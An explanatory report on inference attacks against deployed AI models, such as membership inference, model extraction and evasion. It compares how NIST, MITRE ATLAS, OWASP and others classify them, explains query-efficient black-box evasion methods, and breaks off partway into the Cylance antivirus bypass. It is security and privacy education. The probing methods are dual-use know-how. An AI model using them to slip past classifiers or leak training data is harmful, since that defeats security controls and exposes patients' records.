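# Inference attacks on deployed AI systems: how they differ from evasion and model theft, what they reveal, and how often they are reported

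## Deployed models and what their answers give away

An inference attack uses what an AI system gives out in normal operation to try to deduce something its owner did not mean to disclose. That information may concern the model itself, its training data, or the people who use it. Attackers can do this without breaking into the system, usually by using the same answers every customer gets and sometimes by using a by-product such as the time a reply takes. Security researchers tend to discuss these attacks alongside evasion, which makes a model err, and model theft, which copies it. All three can start with a finished model that outsiders can query.

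### From training to an answer

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within thirty days of going home. It collects the records of 5,000 former patients. Each record is a row of numbers (age, blood pressure, laboratory results, earlier admissions), labelled with whether the patient came back in that time. To train a model, a program predicts the outcome for some rows, measures how far off the predictions were (the loss), and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the next predictions more accurate. It repeats these steps many times. According to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, training uses each example anywhere from a few times to billions of times.

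Training produces a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. It is in effect a long formula whose constants, called parameters, are learned from data. The hospital deploys the classifier by putting it on a server and letting partner clinics send in a patient's row through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program make requests of another. These requests, called queries, do not change the parameters unless the owner keeps training the model on the submitted data.

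The least the server can return is a label, "high risk" or "not high risk". The model normally produces a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a threshold converts that score into a label. A person chooses the threshold, which, as Google notes, is not learned in training. With a threshold of 0.8, a patient who scores 0.9 is labelled high risk and a patient who scores 0.7 is not. Many interfaces also return the score, which is useful to both doctors and attackers. A two-way label carries at most one bit of information per query, while a score printed to four decimal places can take 10,001 values and so carry up to about thirteen bits.

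Language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce free text in small pieces called tokens, each typically a word or part of a word. Before picking a token, the model computes a probability for every token it could use next. Chat users see only the text, but developers can sometimes get the probabilities too. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for programmers, lists them as an optional extra, and Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* includes code that prints each chosen token's probability next to those of the alternatives. Both companies give the probabilities as logarithms, so −0.105 means a probability of about 0.90.

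Whether users can get token probabilities depends on the interface as well as the company. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, LossFunctionary reported that a newer Google interface had dropped the option. Someone replied that the omission was intended, mentioning streamlining but not security. Whatever the reason, an attack that needs token probabilities fails wherever the owner withholds them, unless the attacker finds a substitute.

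Systems also give off signals that nobody designed as output. A program's running time, memory use and power draw can all depend on the data inside it. Security engineers call such a signal a side channel.

### Two meanings of "inference"

To an engineer, inference means running a trained model on an input, as when a clinic sends a row of data and the server computes 0.85, or when a language model generates a reply to a prompt. Statisticians use the word to mean drawing conclusions about what they cannot observe from what they can, and this is the sense in "inference attack". The attacker works backwards from an output such as 0.85 to the model's parameters or to the records used to train it.

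Security writing often uses "inference" in both senses, for running a model and for deducing information. AISI Japan's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a guide from that country's AI Safety Institute, lists model extraction (rebuilding a model from its answers) among attacks "during inference", meaning while the model is running. Evasion also happens while the model is running, but it aims to cause a wrong answer, and any deduction is at most a step towards that. So "inference-time attack" and "inference attack" cover different sets of attacks, and a reader who treats the terms as interchangeable will miscount them.

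Lawyers use "inference" even more broadly than engineers do, though neither sense has to do with attackers. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its capacity to infer how to generate outputs. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), that wording covers building the system as well as using it.

### Black-box and white-box access

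How much an attacker can deduce depends on what the attacker can see. Someone with black-box access can send inputs and see outputs, but can't see the model's internals. The partner clinics have black-box access to the hospital's classifier. White-box access also includes the internals, which are the parameters and the architecture (the layout of the formula that the parameters go into). A developer who publishes a model's parameters for download gives everyone white-box access.

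*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes black-box attacks as the most practical, because the attacker needs only the interface already available to ordinary customers. White-box attacks assume that the attacker can see everything about the system. They are studied largely to improve defenses, since a system that withstands such an attacker should also withstand one who sees less.

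When discussing attacks on training data, Vassilev and colleagues use "white-box" to mean knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters. This is more sensible here than their general definition, which also includes knowledge of the training data and would leave the attacker with nothing to find out. They call the many cases in between "gray-box". An attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or might hold data that resembles the training set without being part of it. The second case is quite realistic for a hospital, because a rival hospital in the next town has thousands of similar patients.

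Black-box access also varies in how many queries it allows and how much each answer reveals. A clinic that may send ten queries a day and gets back only a label is much worse placed to mount an inference attack than one that may send a million and gets back a four-digit score. An attacker must also be given access in the first place. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) separates access for a company's own employees and clients from access for any third party, a distinction that attack research often skips.

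### Why an answer carries information

The link from answers to parameters is the easier one to see. In an example from Google, an amusement park charges 2 euros for entry and 0.50 euros for every hour inside. A visitor who asks for the total price is told 2.50 euros for one hour and 3.50 euros for three. From those two answers, the visitor can work out both constants in the park's formula without seeing the price list. The hospital's classifier has more constants than that. If it is a neural network, it may have millions, and they interact in too many ways for anyone to solve for them by hand. Even so, each score rules out all the parameter settings that would have produced a different score.

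The link from answers to training data is less direct, because the 5,000 records affect the answers only through the model's parameters. The server does not consult the records when it answers, and need not even keep them. Training adjusted the parameters to give a low loss on those records, without regard to anyone else's. The hope is that patterns which fit the old patients will also fit new ones. If the model does clearly better on the records it has seen than on new ones, it has overfitted.

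In a made-up example, two patients with similar records both came back within thirty days. The classifier gives a score of 0.97 to the patient whose record was in its training data and 0.70 to the other. A common loss for this kind of model is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what really happened, so the losses are about 0.03 and 0.36. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) measures overfitting as the average of this kind of gap, which is the expected loss on new records minus the expected loss on training records. When the average gap is large, an unusually confident and correct score is a hint that the record was in the training set, but it isn't proof, because some patients are easy to classify and the model will be right and confident about them whether or not it has seen them.

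Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting, which developers already try to avoid for other reasons, is sufficient for an attacker to gain something but not necessary. To show that it is not necessary, they built a tampered training procedure. Its models perform almost as well on new data as normally trained ones, yet their answers to ordinary queries reveal exactly which records were used in training. The procedure also worked on image-recognition networks, with very little loss of accuracy. This result proves only that such leaks are possible, and it requires someone to sabotage the training, which most owners do not face. It does show that a model can perform well on new patients and still reveal whose records it was trained on.

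Memorisation is a more ordinary reason for the same worry. A model's parameters can come to store particular training examples, or something close to them, as well as general patterns. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that neural networks can memorise randomly selected datasets, and a result by Feldman that memorising training labels is necessary for getting close to the lowest possible error on new data. For example, if only one patient among the 5,000 had a certain rare combination of conditions, the model has no general pattern to learn from, and its best prediction for the next such patient relies on what happened to the first. Some memorisation is therefore part of learning well, and a model is most likely to memorise unusual records, whose subjects may have the most to lose. In a language model, memorisation can be directly visible when the model reproduces a passage of training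 text word for word.

### Three attackers at one hospital

Grosse and colleagues describe an attacker by knowledge, capabilities and goal. At the hospital's interface, the capabilities can be the same in every case (sending a row and reading the score), but the goals differ.

Suppose a partner clinic receives extra money for every high-risk patient. Its manager discovers that adding two obscure, medically irrelevant billing codes to a patient's row raises the score from 0.35 to 0.85, past the threshold. This is evasion, which means crafting an input so that a trained model gives a wrong or unwanted output. The manager may learn a bit about the classifier, but the goal is to get the wrong score.

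A software company wants the classifier without paying for it. It makes up records for 50,000 patients, queries the classifier with each one, stores the scores, and trains its own model to reproduce them. This form of model theft is called model extraction. Breaking into the server and copying the model file would also be model theft, but would require no queries.

An employer who has obtained an employee's medical record might want to know whether that employee was one of the 5,000. The employer can query the classifier with the record, perhaps along with some slightly altered versions, and judge from the scores whether the record was in its training data. This is membership inference, the most studied of the inference attacks on training data. The employer must already have the record, or a good part of it, so the attack adds only one fact. That fact may be trivial or very harmful, depending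 on how the hospital chose its patients. If the hospital trained the classifier on everyone it discharged last year, the employer learns only that the employee was once in hospital, but if it used only patients from a clinic for one rare disease, the employer learns a diagnosis.

Extraction, like inference, involves deducing something from a model's answers, and published classifications disagree about whether to count it as inference. They also include two other kinds of attack that work differently. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples before the model is finished. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read alongside its legitimate instructions.

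### Hits and false alarms

Membership inference gives a yes-or-no answer that can be wrong in two ways, so describing how well it works takes two rates, both from ordinary classification. The true-positive rate is the share of real cases that a test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags. In an example from Google's glossary, a tumour detector flagged 18 of 19 real tumours, a true-positive rate of about 95%. It also wrongly flagged 6 of 458 cases without a tumour, a false-positive rate of about 1.3%.

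Suppose the employer now has 1,000 medical records, of which 100 belong to people in the hospital's training data (these numbers are also invented). The employer chooses a loose or strict cut-off and calls a record a member if the classifier's loss on it falls below that cut-off.

| Cut-off | Members flagged (of 100) | Non-members flagged (of 900) | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Share of flags that are right |
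|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 60 | 90 | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Strict | 12 | 1 | 12% | 0.1% | 92% |

With the loose cut-off, the employer finds most of the members, but there are so many more non-members that any one accusation is more likely to be wrong than right. The strict cut-off finds only 12 of the 100 members, but those 12 face serious consequences.

Yeom and colleagues calculate the attacker's advantage by subtracting the false-positive rate from the true-positive rate. Blind guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores very nearly 1. The loose cut-off looks far better on this measure, at 0.50 against about 0.12 for the strict one. But anyone who wants to name a few people with confidence would pick the strict cut-off.

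## How threat reports and standards classify inference attacks

An analyst with only the server's log would struggle to tell apart the hospital's three attackers: the clinic manager, the software company and the employer. Knowing what each attacker wanted would help, but the analyst would still have to categorise each attack, and security organisations disagree on the categories. Some list inference attacks as a separate category alongside evasion and theft, while others divide them between those two. At least one author treats inference as a technique used in nearly every attack on a deployed model, so the label would hardly distinguish one attack from another.

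### Inference in one company's reports

The security company HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI models, published threat reports in 2024, 2025 and 2026. *Understanding the Threat Landscape for AI-Based Systems* (Pearcy, 2024), a summary of the 2024 report written for the company's website, sorts attacks on AI into three types: attacks on machine-learning algorithms, attacks on generative systems, and supply-chain attacks, which reach a company through a supplier. The section on machine-learning algorithms has headings for data poisoning, evasion and theft, but none for inference.

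Pearcy does cover two acts that other authors call inference, but under other headings. The paragraph on evasion describes attackers who query a model repeatedly to learn its decision boundaries, the dividing lines between inputs that get different labels. The paragraph on theft covers attackers who reconstruct training data as well as those who copy the model. Pearcy does not mention membership inference or attempts to learn facts about the dataset as a whole.

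Classifying the reconstruction of training data as theft makes sense from the owner's side, since a company may have paid a lot for the data. It fits a hospital less well, because if an attacker reconstructs a patient's record, the hospital still has the record and it is the patient who loses privacy. Pearcy notes that these attacks threaten privacy as well as intellectual property, but someone who read only the headings would miss that.

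The company has also described its business in terms that don't match Pearcy's headings. On the web page for its *2024 AI Threat Landscape Report*, HiddenLayer (2024) promises protection from "inference, bypass, extraction attacks, and model theft". HiddenLayer (2025) used the same wording in the press release announcing its next report. "Bypass" is another word for evasion, so the list separates inference from evasion, and it even separates extraction from theft. A HiddenLayer product datasheet also lists inference attacks beside evasion and theft, but a few lines later it describes inference as reconnaissance that could lead to model theft. A newer company description, on a HiddenLayer web page with a 2025 copyright notice, mentions prompt injection, "adversarial manipulation", model theft and supply-chain compromise, but not inference.

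The web summary of HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) also leaves out inference, as well as model theft. It lists five threat areas for security teams to watch: data poisoning and backdoors, supply-chain attacks, prompt injection and guardrail bypass, poisoning of an AI system's memory or reference documents, and evasion. The omissions don't show that attackers have stopped using inference or model theft, because the summary is mostly about agents (AI systems that use tools and act with some independence) and the list is a vendor's selection of topics for its customers, not a count of attacks.

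The company's oldest and most careful treatment is Sestito (2022), *The Tactics Techniques of Adversarial Machine Learning*. It divides attacks on a deployed model into evasion and "oracle attacks", in which the attacker queries the model for clues about its internals or its training data. Oracle attacks include extraction, inversion and membership inference. Sestito describes inference itself as a technique, not a category of attack. The attacker submits an input, records the answer, changes the input a little and repeats. According to Sestito, most if not all attacks on a deployed model depend on this technique, including nearly all evasion. Sestito puts model theft under a separate heading because it is a motive, and oracle attacks are one way to act on it.

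Inference may appear in only some of the company's lists because attackers use it to achieve their goals of evasion and theft, so it has no obvious place in a list sorted by goal.

### Sorting by the harm or by what leaks

In their NIST reference work, Vassilev and colleagues first classify attacks by the attacker's objective, of which there are three for predictive models such as the hospital's classifier. An availability breakdown stops other people from using the system. An integrity violation makes the system perform badly in a way the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks restricted or proprietary information. Under privacy, they index four attacks: data reconstruction, membership inference, property inference (deducing a fact about the training set as a whole) and model extraction. They discuss attribute inference, which deduces an unknown characteristic of a particular person,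 alongside reconstruction and don't give it an index entry.

Evasion counts as an integrity violation, even when the attacker has only query access. If an attacker spends a week querying a spam filter to learn its decision boundary and then gets one message past it, the week of querying has no separate entry.

"Privacy" has a broader meaning in this scheme than in ordinary speech. Extracting a spam filter's parameters counts as a privacy attack, even though they are nobody's personal data. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that traditional security taxonomies would use the term "confidentiality", but explain that researchers on attacks against machine learning have tended to use "privacy" for both the model's secrets and those in its training data. They separate the two into model privacy and data privacy one level down. A count of "privacy attacks" without that breakdown therefore doesn't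 show that any person's data leaked.

The index for generative models keeps membership inference but omits property inference and model extraction. New entries include prompt extraction (getting a system to reveal its hidden instructions) and leaks from other users' interactions. Prompt injection appears four times, under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, because injected instructions can be used in all four kinds of attack.

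In their 2026 survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan classify attacks first by their direction between data and models. Poisoning runs from data to model, because bad data damages the model. Membership inference, model inversion and training-data extraction run from model to data. Model extraction runs from one model to another. A fourth class, data to data, includes attacks such as stripping a watermark from an image. Wang and Luan don't name property inference in any of these classes, although it runs from model to data. They leave out classical adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion, on the ground that other surveys already cover them well.

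AISI Japan uses two classifications. The first sorts twelve attack types by the part of the system the attacker mainly targets: training, the model, its input or its output. It classifies evasion as an attack on the input, and model extraction and "training & reference info gathering" as attacks on the output. "Training & reference info gathering" has six subtypes: membership inference, attribute inference, property inference, model inversion, data reconstruction and data extraction. The boundary between input and output is a little artificial, since a black-box attacker has to send inputs and read outputs in all of these attacks.

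The second classification lists what each attack can do to the system. Six of the twelve attack types can leak training data: information gathering, data poisoning, model poisoning, prompt injection, tampering after training and side channels. Counting only information-gathering attacks would therefore miss the other five routes.

AISI Japan also renamed the category between its first edition (March 2025) and its second (April 2026), from "training data-related info gathering" to "training & reference info gathering", and added data reconstruction as a subtype. The new name also covers attacks on the documents that a language model looks up when it answers. For example, an attacker can test whether a given document is in that collection, regardless of what the model was trained on. Because the category changed, its count could rise from 2025 to 2026 even if attackers did nothing different.

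### Sorting by how the attacker gets at the model

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps a catalogue of attack techniques called ATLAS and reproduces its entries in D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences. The central entry for inference attacks is *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*. Here "inference" has the engineer's meaning of running a model, and "exfiltration" means getting information out. The entry includes three narrower techniques.

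In MITRE D3FEND's *Infer Training Data Membership*, the attacker deduces whether a record was in the training set, or deduces "global characteristics" of that set, so the entry covers both membership inference and property inference. *Invert AI Model* covers reconstructing training data from confidence scores. As worded, it would not cover an attacker who gets a chatbot to print a memorised passage, because that attacker never sees a score. *Extract AI Model* covers copying the model, perhaps to avoid paying for each query.

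ATLAS covers learning a filter's boundary under other techniques. According to MITRE D3FEND's *AI Model Inference API Access*, an attacker with legitimate access to a model can use that access to discover what kind of model it is, to craft and check adversarial inputs, and finally to evade the model. These are separate techniques at separate steps, so one attack can receive several labels. This is an advantage over NIST's scheme because ATLAS records the week spent studying the spam filter even if the attacker never sends the message.

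The OWASP AI Exchange, a guide run by a volunteer community for software security, goes further in sorting by access. Its *Input threats* groups evasion, prompt injection, extraction of sensitive data, copying of the model and exhaustion of its computing resources together because an attacker carries them all out by sending inputs to a deployed system. The main argument for this grouping is that the attacks share defenses. Limiting how many queries each user may send slows the search for inputs that evade the model, as well as membership inference, model inversion and copying. Hiding confidence scores works against many of the same attacks.

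According to an older page of the OWASP AI Exchange, it organises threats by where and how the attack happens, not by impact. Model theft therefore appears in three places, even though the owner may lose the same model each time. An older OWASP table of contents has one entry for theft through use and another for theft of parameters during development. The third route is breaking into a live system. AISI Japan avoids this repetition by leaving theft through a network break-in out of its guide, treating it as ordinary cybercrime.

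### One name for different acts

Even sources that use the same name may mean different acts, and "model inversion" is the least consistent term. Vassilev and colleagues use it for attacks that reconstruct a typical member of a class, such as a face resembling the training photographs of one person, and they say that such attacks can't directly recover the training data. ATLAS uses it for reconstructing the training data itself. OWASP's *Machine Learning Security Top 10* (2023), a draft list of risks, defines it as reverse-engineering a model "to extract information from it", which would cover nearly every attack in this section.

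One of the list's two examples of inversion describes evasion rather than disclosure, although the list has a separate category for evasion called input manipulation. In the example, an advertiser wants automated programs to click on ads, but the advertising platform uses a model to detect them. The advertiser trains a second detector, uses it to infer how the platform's detector responds, and disguises the programs as people.

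The list's entry for membership inference is stranger. OWASP defines it as manipulating the training data so that the model exposes sensitive information, which most other authors would call poisoning. In its example, the attacker trains a model on a financial organisation's records and then queries it to find out whether a particular person's record was among them. But someone who trained the model would already have the records and could check them directly. The list is at version 0.3, and OWASP marks it as a draft on its website, so these may be slips that an editor will fix. Until then, a company that used the definitions to label its incidents would classify some of them oddly.

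Sestito's article quotes a definition of membership inference, which Sestito attributes to NIST, as determining whether data points "belong to the same distribution as the training dataset". Under NIST's current definition, the attack determines whether a particular record was in the training data. A patient in the next town might fit the same distribution as the hospital's 5,000 patients, with a typical age and typical illnesses, without being one of them. A test for the distribution would wrongly flag that patient as a member of the training data.

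IBM's *Membership inference attack*, an entry in the company's atlas of AI risks, uses the term in its conventional sense and classifies the attack under both "privacy" and "inference risks". But the harm it describes is commercial and falls on the model's owner. IBM warns that a competitor could learn what data went into a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses, and then replicate the model or tamper with it.

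*Zen and the Art of Adversarial ML*, a conference talk by Pearce and Severi (2021), uses "inference" most narrowly. It lists four attacks on deployed models: extraction, evasion, inference and inversion. Since inversion is listed separately, "inference" presumably means membership inference or something close to it.

### Five acts under eight schemes

The table shows how each scheme classifies five acts. Probing means learning which inputs a filter lets through, and most of the sources treat it as part of the attack it helps prepare. "Implied" means a source doesn't name the act but has a definition broad enough to cover it.

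| Scheme | Probing a filter's boundary | Testing membership | Reconstructing a record | Estimating a dataset property | Copying a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearcy | Evasion | No heading | Theft | No heading | Theft |
| Sestito | Evasion, by way of inference | Oracle attack | Oracle attack | Oracle attack (implied) | Oracle attack, then theft |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Integrity | Privacy | Privacy | Privacy | Privacy |
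| MITRE D3FEND (ATLAS entries) | Preparing an attack | Exfiltration | Exfiltration | Exfiltration, with membership | Exfiltration |
| OWASP (top ten) | Input manipulation, or inversion | Membership inference | Inversion | Inversion (implied) | Theft |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Evasion | Sensitive data extraction | Sensitive data extraction | Sensitive data extraction (implied) | Model exfiltration |
| AISI Japan | Evasion | Information gathering | Information gathering | Information gathering | Model extraction |
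| Wang and Luan | Set aside | Model to data | Model to data | Model to data (implied) | Model to model |

The sources agree most on membership inference and reconstruction, which share a heading in six of the eight rows. They disagree most on model copying. NIST and ATLAS group it with leaks of training data, while Wang and Luan, AISI Japan and the OWASP AI Exchange classify it separately.

Suppose investigators record 100 incidents in a year: 50 cases of boundary probing, 30 of model copying, 12 membership tests, 6 reconstructions and 2 estimates of a dataset property. The number of inference attacks depends heavily on which of these categories the definition includes.

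The number of inference attacks among the same 100 attacks depends on the classification used. All 100 used inference in Sestito's broad sense of a technique. NIST's privacy heading would cover 50, as would ATLAS's entry for exfiltration through the interface. AISI Japan's information-gathering type would cover 20, and membership inference alone accounts for 12. Under Pearcy's headings, none would count as inference attacks; 50 would be evasion, 36 would be theft, and 14 would fit no heading.

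### Goal, asset or technique

Each basis of classification has reasonable arguments behind it, but they classify attacks that serve two purposes differently. Sestito mentions two real cases that are good tests. In 2019 the firm Skylight Cyber worked out which strings of text, added to malware, would make Cylance's antivirus model pass it as harmless. In the other case, proof-of-concept code copied the model that the email-security company Proofpoint used to score messages. Sestito classifies the Cylance case as evasion and the Proofpoint case as theft.

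Sorting attacks by goal helps defenders predict what an attacker will do next. If the hospital knows that the clinic manager wants money, it can audit that clinic's high-risk patients. Goals also separate attackers who deserve different responses, such as a fraudster and a researcher testing the system. But the Proofpoint copy could serve more than one goal. A rival company could sell it as a product, while a spammer could use it to test messages in private until one got through. Both might need the same queries to build it. Sestito notes that copies serve both purposes, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that model extraction is often a step towards another attack, though they still classify it under privacy.

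A defender who classifies attacks by the attacker's goal therefore has to guess, and the guess is hardest early on, when stopping the attack would do the most good. Unknown motives also affect incident statistics. The person recording such an incident either leaves it out of the count or assigns it the goal they think likely, and two careful people could easily disagree.

Attacks can be sorted by the exposed asset without guessing the attacker's motive. The Proofpoint copy exposed a model, whatever anyone meant to do with it. Sorting this way also shows who has been harmed. A hospital whose training records leak has patients to contact, but if only the model's parameters leak, the loss is mostly the hospital's own. For a regulator concerned with personal data, this is probably the most useful of the three ways to classify attacks.

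The Cylance case is much harder to classify. The leak revealed which strings led the model to rate a file as safe. Recording this as a disclosure about a model would be accurate, but it would omit that malware could then get past the antivirus software. Wang and Luan have a similar problem. They note that an attacker can use an extracted copy of a model to make adversarial inputs, but they have to label that step "data to data", the class they otherwise use for watermark removal and code-breaking.

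Attacks on the same asset can also need different defences. Vassilev and colleagues discuss differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much an attacker can learn about any one record in a dataset. It doesn't prevent someone from estimating what share of the hospital's patients smoke, even though those patients' records are the asset in both cases. A defender who relies on differential privacy alone to protect "training data" could still be exposed to that kind of inference.

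The person running the server has a strong reason to classify attacks by technique, because the server's log is enough to do so without knowing what the attacker wanted. Both the Cylance and the Proofpoint attackers could learn by sending inputs and studying the answers, and a limit on queries might have slowed either of them.

Query limits offer less protection than they appear to against attacks that need few queries. AISI Japan's tables list some membership-inference methods that require massive numbers of queries and others that require only the ability to submit an input. An employer testing a single medical record might stay far below any sensible limit. The OWASP AI Exchange also acknowledges that limits may be unsuitable for systems such as emergency dispatch, where blocking a real request could be worse than the attack.

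Recording only an attack's technique causes more problems for statisticians than for defenders. A leaked diagnosis and a copied spam filter are counted in the same group, so the total is a poor measure of harm. Attacks that combine techniques are also easy to misclassify. Wang and Luan cite work in which poisoning the training data made a model more vulnerable to membership inference. An attacker who did both would expose training records, but someone filling in a form that allows only one technique might well write "poisoning", and counts of inference attacks would then omit the leak.

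Allowing several labels for each incident, as ATLAS does, fixes that problem but creates a smaller one, because adding up the labels counts techniques rather than incidents. For example, a single campaign would get at least three labels if the attacker copied a model, used the copy to reconstruct training records, and used it again to prepare an evasion.

Broad headings can also hide differences in the evidence. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS entries, lists the maturity of membership inference as "feasible" and that of model extraction as "realized". ATLAS puts both under its heading for exfiltration through the interface, so a report that gave only that heading could make readers think real attackers were known to do both.

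A classification can use more than one basis. AISI Japan already records the type of attack and its impact separately, and an incident record could add a third column for the goal. The Proofpoint entry would then list repeated queries to train a copy as the attack, the scoring model under impact, and the goal as unknown. The Cylance entry would list repeated changes to an input as the attack, facts about the antivirus model under impact, and evasion as the goal. A defender could sort the records by attack type and a privacy regulator by impact, and a statistician could report how many goals were unknown instead of guessing them. Results from a survey that lets respondents tick only one box per incident can't be re-sorted this way.

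## Probing a model to prepare an evasion

The clinic manager who found two billing codes that raise a patient's score probably tried many others first. Most changes to a patient's row have little or no effect on the score, so someone who wants a particular answer has to find out which changes matter before building an input that uses them. That search is inference, and it overlaps with the evasion because the manager also learns from every doctored row that fails.

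Vassilev and colleagues divide black-box evasion into score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence scores, and decision-based attacks, which use only the final label and which other researchers call "hard-label" attacks. The main difficulty in both is keeping the number of queries down, and they say recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

### Probing with scores

Suppose the hospital's interface returns scores to four decimal places, and each patient's row has 40 entries, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The manager submits a row and gets a score of 0.3500, then raises one entry by 0.01, resubmits the row and gets 0.3560. The score rose by 0.006, so the slope for that entry is 0.6. The manager does the same for the other 39 entries and has 40 slopes after a total of 41 queries. Together, the slopes estimate the gradient, which is the direction in which the score rises fastest.

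The manager then moves the row in that direction and measures the slopes again, because a neural network's slopes change from one input to another. A few rounds may be enough to cross the threshold of 0.8. The manager learns how the classifier behaves around one patient, but not its formula. Some slopes are also useless in practice. Adding a billing code is easy, but someone who glances at the patient's file might notice a false age.

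A typical test image consists of about 150,000 numbers, so measuring every slope once would take about 150,000 queries. Attackers instead make a rough estimate from a modest number of random changes, each of which alters many numbers at once.

### Probing with labels alone

If the interface returns only a label, a small change to the input usually leaves the label the same, so the attacker can't measure a slope. The attacker instead has to look for the point where the label changes.

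An imaginary spam filter blocks a message when links make up more than 0.637 of it. The spammer doesn't know that number, but knows that a message without links passes and a message of nothing but links doesn't. A test message at 0.5 passes, so the threshold is at least 0.5. One at 0.75 fails, one at 0.625 passes and one at 0.6875 fails. These four answers narrow the range to 1/16 of its original width. Each further answer halves it again, so ten answers narrow it to 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1024. No other method of asking ten yes-or-no questions can guarantee a narrower range than this one, called bisection, because ten such answers have only 1,024 possible combinations.

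A real filter weighs many features together. For example, it might allow more links from a known sender, or fewer in a short message. The decision boundary is then a surface rather than a single point on a scale. Bisection still works along any straight line from a blocked input to one that passes, but it finds only the point where that line crosses the surface.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers usually apply this to image classifiers. They start with an image that the model labels correctly and find random noise, or another image, that gets a different label. They then bisect the line between the two to find where the label flips. That point is often so far from the original that the picture is visibly damaged, so the attacker has to look for another direction in which the boundary is closer. Measuring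 the distance by bisection takes about ten queries per direction, so a single pass over 150,000 directions would take about 1.5 million queries.

### Cutting the number of queries

An attacker can use fewer queries by testing whether the boundary is closer or farther in a new direction, instead of measuring its exact distance. Suppose the attacker knows that the boundary lies at distance 5 in the current direction. The attacker picks a slightly different direction and queries the point at distance 5. If the label has flipped, the boundary is closer in the new direction; if not, it is farther away. A method called Sign-OPT combines about 200 of these one-query comparisons into a rough gradient. Measuring the distance in the same 200 directions with ten-step bisections would take about 2,000 queries.

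Attackers can also test fewer directions. Neighbouring pixels in an image tend to matter in similar ways, so several methods change smooth patches instead of single pixels. RayS, a method from 2020, changes every number in the image by the same amount and searches only for whether each should go up or down. It reverses the changes in half the image at a time, keeps the reversal if the boundary gets closer, and moves on to quarters and eighths. Liu and colleagues improve on this by choosing a starting pattern based on the image's mix of coarse and fine detail, which requires no queries. They then reverse whole patches of that pattern, leaving 6,000 to 20,000 units to search instead of 150,000.

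Other methods use outside knowledge or reuse what earlier queries revealed. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) takes suggested directions from models the attacker already has and gives more weight to the better ones. This works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries, though Liu and colleagues warn that it works much less well when the attacker's model and the target have different architectures. Xu, Cheng and colleagues add momentum in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025). Their method tracks the direction of earlier steps and estimates the gradient a little further along that path.

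None of these methods maps the whole boundary. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which correctly choosing whether to raise or lower the most influential 20–30% of an image's pixel values was enough to fool the model more than 70% of the time.

### What a query budget buys

Liu and colleagues tested their method on 200 images per model and allowed each number in an image to change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. ResNet-50 is a standard image classifier, and CLIP is a larger model that links images to text. ADBA was the strongest earlier method in their comparison. The table shows the share of images for which each attack produced a wrong label within the budget.

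| Queries allowed per image | Liu and colleagues, ResNet-50 | ADBA, ResNet-50 | Liu and colleagues, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55% | 22.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 66% | 49.5% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 93.5% | 78.5% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 99% | 88.5% |

The new method helps mostly when the attacker makes few queries. On ResNet-50, an attacker with 50 queries succeeds more than twice as often with it, while one with 3,000 gains almost nothing. A variant with its patch size fixed in advance fooled ResNet-50 on 37% of images within ten queries, the same number the spammer needed to find one threshold. The choice of patch size somewhat favored that variant, because Liu and colleagues picked the size that had done best on average in their tests.

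They also attacked four commercial image-labelling services, from Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga, and report needing only 10 to 20 queries, compared with tens or hundreds for ADBA. Their query averages leave out failed attacks, which makes them lower than they would otherwise be. Even so, a limit of ten queries a day would delay such an attacker by only a day or so.

These numbers don't carry over directly to spam or malware. Any wrong label counted as a success, and a classifier with a thousand labels has 999 wrong ones, some for things that look alike. An image with altered pixels is also still an image, whereas altered malware still has to run. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of network-security classifiers, which found that methods built for images produce inputs that could not exist in practice. Someone attacking a security product therefore needs a change that affects the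 model's output without stopping the program from working.

### The Cylance bypass

Skylight Cyber found a change of that kind in 2019. HiddenLayer's founders worked at Cylance at the time, and HiddenLayer traces its origins to the episode. Its website describes "an inference attack" that exposed the model's weaknesses and let attackers make files able to "infect every Cylance customer". Sestito, HiddenLayer's chief executive, similarly said in Dark Reading's *Startup Aims to Secure AI, Machine Learning Development* (2022) that the attackers used the product itself to interact with the model until they knew where it was weakest. Both descriptions sound like black-box probing.

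In Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the researchers began by turning on detailed logging in Cylance's antivirus product. The log gave each file a score from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most benign). A slightly altered copy of the hacking tool Mimikatz got −852.

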